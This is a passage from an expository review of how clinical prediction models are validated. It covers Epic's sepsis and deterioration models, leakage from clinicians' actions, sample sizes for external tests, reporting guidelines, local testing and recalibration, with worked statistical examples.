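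These AUCs are not directly comparable with the 0.63 from 2021, because the newer studies include people who visited an emergency department and went home. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained version of the model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. Emergency visits that did not lead to admission made up 68% of the encounters. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Much of the higher figure comes from distinguishing very sick people from those well enough to go home.

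The choice of sepsis definition had an effect of similar size. Dutta and colleagues tested one model on the same encounters under three standard definitions and obtained AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Two hospitals using different definitions could therefore report AUCs that differ by 0.09 even if the model worked equally well at both.

Tuttle and colleagues also found that the measured performance of a model that makes a new prediction every 15 minutes depends on how researchers score it. The AUC of 0.86 uses one score per stay, which is the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. When the team assessed each hour of each stay separately, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24.

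When the team simulated silencing each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, as many hospitals do to limit interruptions to staff, the AUC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. The figure for whole stays is reasonable for a hospital that uses the score to put patients on a watch list, but the hourly figure is closer to what nurses who must respond to every alert will experience.

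### The Deterioration Index and COVID-19

The Epic Deterioration Index is a score from 0 to 100, based on age, vital signs, nursing assessments and blood tests. Epic developed it on data from 2012 to 2016. In April 2020, dozens of American hospitals were using it to predict which COVID-19 patients would become critically ill, though many were still trying to find out whether it worked for them, according to KFF Health News' *‘Err On The Side Of Patient Care’*.

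A month later, Epic (2020) announced that 21 organisations were using the index for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients and that a study at six health systems had shown it to be effective. Epic gave few figures, but reported that in more than 40% of cases where a patient needed a ventilator, the index had shown a high risk over three hours earlier. The index therefore gave no such warning in up to 60% of cases, and Epic did not report how often a high score was a false alarm.

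*Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) was the first independent test of Epic's Deterioration Index in any group of patients. It included 392 patients admitted with COVID-19 to the University of Michigan between March and May 2020, of whom 103 (26%) died or needed intensive care or a ventilator. The AUC was 0.79, almost the same as the average of 0.80 from Epic's own three sites.

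At a threshold of 68.8, the index flagged 14% of the patients. Of those, 74% deteriorated, typically about a day after the first alert. But the index missed 61% of the patients who deteriorated. The team chose this threshold using the same patients, so these figures are probably too optimistic.

Hospitals short of beds also wanted to know which patients they could safely move elsewhere. Among 286 patients still at risk after 48 hours, the index had an AUC of only 0.65, and one in ten of those with low-risk scores later deteriorated. The mildest and most severe cases had already left the group by then, so the remaining patients were harder to rank.

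Patel and colleagues list two further tests of the index in COVID-19 patients. The AUC was 0.80 in 607 patients at Michigan but 0.63 in 500 patients from a study of whether chest X-rays could improve the index. The average AUC was 0.79 across all 15 groups of patients in their review, most of whom did not have COVID-19. At seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, the AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85.

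That average leaves out a less favourable study. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) examined more than five million predictions for 13,737 patients in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*. The index's discrimination was acceptable when measured per prediction but poor when measured per hospital stay. Tuttle and colleagues found the reverse for the sepsis model, so neither method always gives the more favourable result.

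Few of Epic's other models have had as much outside scrutiny. Patel and colleagues found 22 external studies of seven Epic tools, and two of the tools had only one study each. Most of the studies did not report calibration. The average AUC was clearly below Epic's own figures for the sepsis model, a readmission model (0.70 against 0.73) and an end-of-life model (0.76 against 0.89). According to Vaidya, Epic's spokesperson replied that the studies mostly concerned first-generation models and that the company already advises customers to validate its models locally.

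### Predicting what doctors already suspect

A model that runs during a hospital stay can score well by picking up signs that doctors have already acted. When doctors suspect sepsis, they order blood cultures and antibiotics, and the model draws on the records of those orders. The first version of the sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They tested the first version of the model three times on the same stays, each time discarding more of the later predictions:

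| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment or testing for sepsis as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranked patients no better than chance. This row covers the period when a warning would be most useful, because in 85% of sepsis cases treatment or testing had begun before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Some of the drop in performance is unavoidable because earlier predictions are based on fewer measurements.

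Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that the data used by Epic's sepsis model encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and reported benefits to patients (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*).

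The second version seems to depend much less on doctors' actions. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate (a blood test for poor circulation), the AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. The results were less clear at Mass General Brigham, where leaving out predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUC under the definition used to train the model, but leaving out those made after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75.

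An ordinary external test does not detect this problem, because doctors at the new hospital also order cultures when they suspect sepsis. To find it, researchers have to check when each prediction was made. The risk is smaller for a CT model that makes one prediction from a scan on arrival, but the risk rises if doctors order the scan because a patient is getting worse.

### When an alert prevents the outcome

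Once doctors act on a model's alerts, its later test results depend on how well they treat the patients it flags. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra care, and that a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. If doctors respond to every alert and prevent half of the deteriorations among flagged patients, the same predictions give these results:

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Doctors act on the alerts |
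|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 200 | 120 |
| Flagged, and deteriorate | 160 | 80 |
| Flagged, and do not deteriorate | 160 | 240 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Specificity | 80% | 73% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 25% |

A hospital that saw only the second column might switch off a model that was helping to prevent 80 deteriorations. Refitting the model to these records would also make it underestimate the risk of the patients who benefit most from an alert.

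Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals that began sending Deterioration Index alerts to their rapid response teams. Deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, an 18% reduction in the odds of death after adjustment for differences in risk. The researchers also credit staff training and greater awareness, so the index alone may have contributed less.

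Even so, a model that correctly predicted a 23% risk of death for such patients before the programme would have overestimated their risk afterwards. An effect of this size would affect the model's calibration more than its ranking of patients, and is unlikely to explain an AUC as low as 0.63.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Under Wong and colleagues' definition, a patient can count as having sepsis only if doctors order cultures and give antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help the patient meet the definition. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived and the hospitals were already using alerts from the old one.

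Running a model silently, so that it records scores without showing them to anyone, avoids both distortions. The tests at Mass General Brigham and at the three hospitals near Boston were silent, and so was the Michigan test of the Deterioration Index in COVID-19 patients. Wong and colleagues could not run their model silently because their hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

### COVID-19 CT models in clinical use

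There is little sign that COVID-19 CT prognosis models reached widespread routine use. The Center for Health Journalism's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* reports a survey of decision tools that 26 of 80 hospitals answered. Twelve of them had used machine learning or automated decision systems in their pandemic response. Epic's Deterioration Index was one of the most common tools, and several hospitals had built their own, for example to predict who would test positive. With so few answers, the survey cannot rule out that some hospitals used CT models.

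AI-severity appears to be the only COVID-19 CT prognosis model with documented hospital use, in the radiology department at Gustave Roussy. That hospital had also supplied the external test patients, so the department had evidence of how the model performed on its own patients, which many users of Epic's models lacked. The evidence supported ranking patients by risk more than it supported the developers' high-risk threshold, which had missed over half of the severe cases. No published study seems to report whether the department's five-level score remained accurate in later waves or changed how doctors treated patients.

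## What makes an external test adequate, and the case for local testing instead

The external test of AI-severity had only 40 events. That is enough to show that a model ranks patients better than chance, but it leaves considerable doubt about whether its predicted risks are accurate.

### How many patients an external test needs

The usual rule of thumb is that an external test should include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. Steyerberg prefers more than 250 of each, according to *External validation of clinical prediction models*.

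In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) studied how the number of events affects external validation, using six models that predict cardiovascular disease or diabetes within ten years. They had records of more than two million British general practice patients, so they knew almost exactly how well each model performed in that population. They then drew samples with between 5 and 1,000 events, 10,000 samples of each size, and compared each model's performance in the samples with its performance in the full population.

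For QRISK2, a British score for cardiovascular risk, more than 80% of the samples with 100 events gave a c-index (the AUC's equivalent for outcomes that occur over time) within 5% of the true value. Assessing calibration required far more data. The women's version of QRISK2 overestimates risk in the highest-risk patients, and even samples with 1,000 events did not show the full size of the error. The team recommends at least 100 events and preferably 200 or more.

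Researchers often publish much smaller tests. One test of a surgical risk score included 155 patients, eight of whom died, and had a reported c-index of 0.95. Another study had a single event and a reported c-index of 1.00, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

A reader can estimate the uncertainty of a published AUC with a formula that Hanley and McNeil derived in 1982. For an AUC of *A*, measured in *m* patients with the outcome and *n* without it:

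standard error = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*mn*)}

Here *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) approximates the chance that two random patients with the outcome both rank above a random patient without it. *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) approximates the chance that a random patient with the outcome ranks above two random patients without it.

If a model has an AUC of 0.89 in a test the size of Zheng's, with 10 patients who had the event and 62 who did not, then *Q*₁ is 0.802, *Q*₂ is 0.838 and *A*² is 0.792. The standard error is therefore √(3.00/620), or about 0.07. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to above 1, which is impossible for an AUC, because the approximation is rough with so few events. A model with a true AUC of 0.75 would score 0.89 or better in about one such test in 15. With ten times as many patients in each group, the standard error would be 0.02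 and the interval would be 0.85 to 0.93.

The sample size needed depends on more than the number of events. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, replace the rule of thumb with a calculation for each model. Researchers state how common they expect the outcome to be, how well they expect the model to perform and how they expect its predicted risks to be distributed. They also choose how narrow they want each confidence interval to be. The calculation gives a sample size for each interval, and researchers need the largest.

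As an example, they use the ISARIC 4C deterioration model, which they think needs a new test because vaccines and new treatments arrived after it was developed. They assume that 43% of patients deteriorate and that the model's AUC is 0.77.

| Measure | Width of confidence interval | Patients needed | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Observed ÷ predicted events | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
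| Standardised net benefit, acting at a 30% risk | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |

The test therefore needs 949 patients, about four times as many as the 100-event rule implies. Riley and colleagues showed the benefit of a larger sample by simulating tests of a model whose predicted risks were exactly right. For patients with the same predicted risk, the observed risk typically varied from one test to another by 20 to 25 percentage points with 100 events and by 5 to 15 points with 408.

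If a hospital's patients are more alike in risk, as they would be where only moderately ill patients are scanned, the calibration slope is harder to estimate and the test needs even more patients.

None of the three COVID-19 CT tests with known event counts in the 2020 review comes close to these numbers. The Belgian and German test by Dirks and colleagues had 432 events, probably enough to assess calibration, but they did not report it.

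Two studies from 2026 treated their small external tests differently. *Development and external validation of a risk prediction model*, on the failure of intravenous drips, had 48 events in its external group. It calls the result an initial assessment and advises caution about calibration. *Development and Validation of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Recurrent Osteoporotic Fractures* had 90 events in its external group and only 50 patients without one. The researchers did not calculate a sample size beforehand, and they justify theirs as close to the 100-event minimum, which is itself too low for a firm conclusion about calibration.

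### Conditions other than size

The testers must use the model exactly as its developers published it, including any threshold. If they refit its weights, or try several versions and report the best, they have developed a new model that still needs a test.

The test patients must be independent of every step of development. That rules out duplicates in merged image collections and patients whose scans helped train a lung-outlining network. The term "external" can also be applied loosely. In *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a 2026 review of seven models for an infection in dialysis patients, one model (14%) had an external test under a strict definition and three (43%) did under a looser one.

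Studies need to report calibration alongside the AUC, with confidence intervals for both. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call it the "Achilles heel" of predictive analytics. For example, AI-severity's AUC held up at Gustave Roussy, but its predicted risks were too low.

The test patients should also resemble the patients a hospital will use the model on. For Riley and colleagues, this includes the mix of patients, how common the outcome is, and how and when staff measure the predictors. Ning and colleagues would test a model mainly on new patients from its intended population, and use other populations only for a compelling practical need.

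Testing a model at one external hospital, however large, doesn't measure how much its performance varies between hospitals. Testing at a handful gives only a rough estimate. Suppose the AUC varies between the tested hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.04. With five hospitals, the usual 95% prediction interval for the AUC at another hospital would extend about 0.14 either side of the average. With ten, it would extend about 0.10. With three, the interval would be wider than the whole range from guessing (0.5) to perfect ranking (1.0).

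### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask for

Two sets of guidance now cover most of these conditions. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist of 27 items that authors should report, replacing a 2015 version. Under the checklist, authors should justify the size of the development and test groups separately and give the number of events in each. They should explain how they chose any threshold, describe how the test patients differ from the development patients, and give confidence intervals for performance. If they examined differences between hospitals or recalibrated the model, they should report the results. They should also supply the full model, as a formula or code, so that others can test it, or state any restrictions on access.

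TRIPOD+AI covers reporting only. A study can follow every item and still be a poor test, provided that its authors describe its faults.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is for judging the study itself. It divides the older PROBAST checklist into 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it. How well a model was built doesn't determine how well it was tested, and a sound test can expose a badly built model. The testing questions cover leakage, sample size, missing data, whether cross-validation or the bootstrap included every step of model building, and whether the researchers assessed performance properly, for example by including calibration.

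Moons and colleagues distinguish bias, a systematic error in the measured performance, from imprecision, which comes from testing on few patients. A small test is not necessarily biased, but selective publication can inflate the results of small tests as a group.

Neither set of guidance makes an external test compulsory. Under PROBAST+AI, reviewers can rate a model's performance at low risk of bias without an external test if its developers used a large dataset, validated the model internally and did well in the other domains. This is reasonable for a claim about new patients from the same hospitals. Reviewers rate the result's applicability to hospital F separately.

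PROBAST+AI will be hard to use on older studies. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review, kept the original PROBAST as its main tool because many of the studies it reviewed did not report the information needed for PROBAST+AI. A full PROBAST+AI rating would mostly have measured missing information. The COVID-19 CT papers from 2020 have the same problem.

### Performance that varies by place and time

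Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no test can validate a model once and for all, because patients and the way staff measure predictors differ between hospitals and change over time. A model's performance therefore has a range, not a single true value. A good result at hospital F in April 2020 may not hold at another hospital, or at hospital F a year later.

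In the first part of their series on evaluating prediction models, Collins and colleagues warn that readers can mistake the word "validated" for approval to use a model in practice. The TRIPOD+AI team accepts this argument and uses "evaluation" instead.

The evidence from COVID-19 supports the objection. Even the 4C Mortality Score, which did best in the 18-country re-test, could predict far too many or far too few deaths at a new site. But external tests are still worth running. In the same re-test, the range of likely AUCs at a new site was much narrower for the 4C score than for Hu's model, which would matter to a hospital choosing between them. Only tests at many hospitals can measure such a range. Van Calster and colleagues therefore call for more testing of promising models.

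### The bootstrap and internal-external validation instead

Another objection is that setting aside one hospital for testing, like splitting patients at random, leaves fewer patients for fitting the model and gives a noisy result. In a 2016 commentary that Ning and colleagues cite, Steyerberg and Harrell prefer the bootstrap and internal-external validation to a small external test.

Developers lose precision when they test a model on only one hospital. Suppose a dataset covers five hospitals, each with 200 patients and 40 events, and the true AUC is 0.80. A test on one hospital has a margin of error of about ±0.09. If the developers instead leave out each hospital in turn, the average of the five AUCs has a margin of about ±0.04, as precise as a single test with 200 events, assuming that the hospitals do not really differ. The developers can also see how the five results vary, and they still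 fit the final model to all 1,000 patients.

An outside dataset may lack predictors that a model needs. *Developing and validating risk prediction models in an individual participant data meta-analysis* describes how Steyerberg and colleagues tried to test their head injury models on patients from another trial, CRASH. CRASH had not recorded laboratory values, low oxygen or low blood pressure, so they could test only the simplest model and a variant of a fuller one.

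The objection is convincing for a team with data from many hospitals, as the STOIC organisers had. But many COVID-19 CT teams had data from only one or two, which is too few for internal-external validation to show much. Hospitals that pool their data also tend to be in the same country, cover the same period and record outcomes in the same way, so leaving one out cannot reveal a problem common to all of them. Internal-external validation is a better use of the development data than a small external split, but it does not replace a later, larger test by other researchers.

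### Gaps that come from dissimilar patients

A low score at a new hospital may also reflect unusual patients more than a faulty model. Debray and colleagues' membership model compares whole groups of patients. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, May 2026) proposed scoring each patient separately.

They train an autoencoder on development patients only. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. The reconstruction error is larger for patients unlike those in the development data, so it measures how unusual a new patient is. Developers can share the trained network with other hospitals without sharing patient records, which is not possible with a membership model.

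The team tried this on 10,693 patients who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. They fitted a model to predict death within 30 days using data from four hospitals, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each hospital had been the test site. They measured performance with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Lower scores are better.

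At four of the five hospitals, the external score was worse than the internal one. When the team gave more weight to test patients who resembled the development patients, the gap shrank or vanished at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, but remained at Hospital 5. They concluded that a model that seemed to fail at Hospital 4 would still be suitable for the four hospitals that supplied its data, if staff withheld its predictions for very unusual patients.

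The Brier score makes this pattern harder to interpret. Even if the prediction is right, a patient whose true risk is 3% adds 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.029, to the expected score. A patient whose true risk is 10% adds 0.09. If unusual patients are sicker, they will have worse scores even under a perfect model. The team also found differences in AUC between familiar and unusual patients, but AUC depends on case mix too.

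Hospital 4 also had few deaths, about 78 among 2,005 patients (3.9%). The team divided the patients into ten groups by similarity and found that error rose sharply in the last group, but there were only about eight deaths per group on average.

The team suspects that patients at Hospital 5 had a different risk of death from patients with the same predictors at the other four hospitals. The death rate at Hospital 5 was 2.7%, against 3.4% at the other four, and weighting raised it only to 2.8%. But a lower death rate would normally improve a Brier score, so the lower rate alone cannot explain a worse score.

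How much the objection matters depends on where the model will be used. It gives the original hospitals a good reason not to discard a model after one bad result elsewhere. But Hospital F must also treat its unusual patients, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that the assessment should include such patients in that case. In their data, predictions were worse for unusual patients at all five hospitals. Knowing the reason for a low score can help F decide which patients to exclude or how to adapt the model, but it does not improve the existing predictions. The method also needs enough development patients to train the autoencoder, and many CT studies have too few.

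### Repeated local testing

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, go further and would replace external validation with local testing. They argue that researchers choose external datasets mainly because they are available, so a test covers one population at one time, while companies sell the model to hospitals everywhere. Many models also use operational inputs, which reflect how a hospital delivers care and not only the patient's biology. They would not expect such a model to work everywhere, and would question how a model for predicting readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

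They also argue that an AUC from another hospital does not show whether a model leads to better decisions. They recommend a routine that software companies already use for their own models:

1. Test the model on the hospital's own past records before using it.
2. Run it silently on current patients and compare its predictions with what happens.
3. Adjust it using the data from the silent period.
4. Repeat the test regularly for as long as the model is in use.

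Experience with deployed models supports much of the case for local testing. The revised Epic Sepsis Model needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory, and Michigan could not have found its threshold by testing the model at a third hospital.

When hospital F tests a model developed on other hospitals' data, this local test is itself an external validation, done at the hospital that matters most to F. The disagreement is over whether F still needs results from other hospitals.

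A hospital that tests models locally still needs external tests done elsewhere, because its staff could not run hundreds of published COVID-19 models silently, without showing clinicians the output. The London re-test of 22 models gave other hospitals a reason to drop most of them before spending any time on them.

Local testing also takes time. Suppose hospital F scans 20 COVID-19 patients a week, six of whom become severely ill. It would need 17 weeks to collect 100 events and 68 weeks to collect 408. The first wave in France peaked and subsided within about two months, so F would have had to decide before its own results were informative. Youssef and colleagues cite a general deterioration model that researchers adapted to COVID-19 with data from the first few weeks of the pandemic. This shows that researchers can adapt a good existing model quickly, but not that they can check a new one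 in a few weeks.

Frequent checks on few patients also produce false alarms. If F tests its model's calibration every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A hospital that adjusted its model after every alarm would often be fitting it to noise. Doctors' responses to the predictions can also make a useful model appear to be getting worse.

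A hospital with few events can still learn something. Riley and colleagues' calculation also works in reverse, so staff can find out how precise a result their existing records would give before they start. The simplest check compares the number of events with the number the model predicted. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from the ratio divided by *k* to the ratio multiplied by *k*, where:

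*k* = exp(1.96 × √((1 − share of patients with the outcome) / number of events))

With 30 events among 100 patients, *k* is 1.35. If the model predicted 30 events, the ratio is 1 and the interval is 0.74 to 1.35, so F could miss a moderate error. If it predicted 60, the ratio is 0.5 and the interval is 0.37 to 0.67, so F can be confident that the model greatly overestimates risk.

For anything more precise, a small hospital should pool its patients with those of similar hospitals, while still examining each hospital's results separately. It can rely on larger external tests for the AUC and use its own patients mainly to check the average predicted risk. If neither is possible, it can run the model without showing clinicians the predictions until enough events have accumulated.

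### Recalibration

When a model ranks patients well but its predicted risks are too high or too low, a hospital can often correct the risks without refitting the model. The simplest method shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so that the predicted risks add up to the number of events observed.

At Gustave Roussy the amount would be 0.53, the calibration intercept of AI-severity there. A predicted risk of 22% changes as follows:

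log-odds before = ln(0.22/0.78) = −1.27

log-odds after = −1.27 + 0.53 = −0.74

corrected risk = 1/(1 + e^0.74) = 0.32

The correction multiplies every patient's odds by 1.7. Patients stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but more of them pass a fixed threshold. Flagging patients with a corrected risk above 37.5% is the same as flagging those with an original prediction above 26%. If the calibration slope is also wrong, the hospital can multiply the log-odds by a second number to make the predictions more or less extreme.

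The correction is less reliable when it is estimated from fewer patients. The confidence interval for the intercept at Gustave Roussy was 0.09 to 1.08, so the corrected risk for the same patient could be from 24% to 45%. The hospital would need about four times as many patients to halve the width of the intercept's confidence interval.

Ning and colleagues would often prefer to develop a new model for a new population, following the methods of a good existing study. With thousands of local patients, that may well work better. A hospital with 40 events could estimate one correction to an existing model with some confidence, but a new CT model fitted to so few events would almost certainly overfit.

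Patients used to recalibrate a model cannot also be used to test its calibration. Recalibration makes the predicted number of events equal the observed number in those patients, so the calibration intercept becomes 0 however poor the model is. Suppose a model correctly predicts 30 events per 100 patients, but by chance 36 occur in the first 100. Recalibration raises the prediction to 36, which matches those patients but is too high for the next 100. Gupta and colleagues recalibrated the London models on the same patients they used to compare net benefit, which gave those models an advantage.

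The remedy is to recalibrate on earlier patients and test on later ones. A hospital that checks its model every three months can test the current version on the latest patients before adding them to the data for the next recalibration. The hospital then uses every patient for both testing and recalibration, but never tests a version of the model on patients used to recalibrate it.
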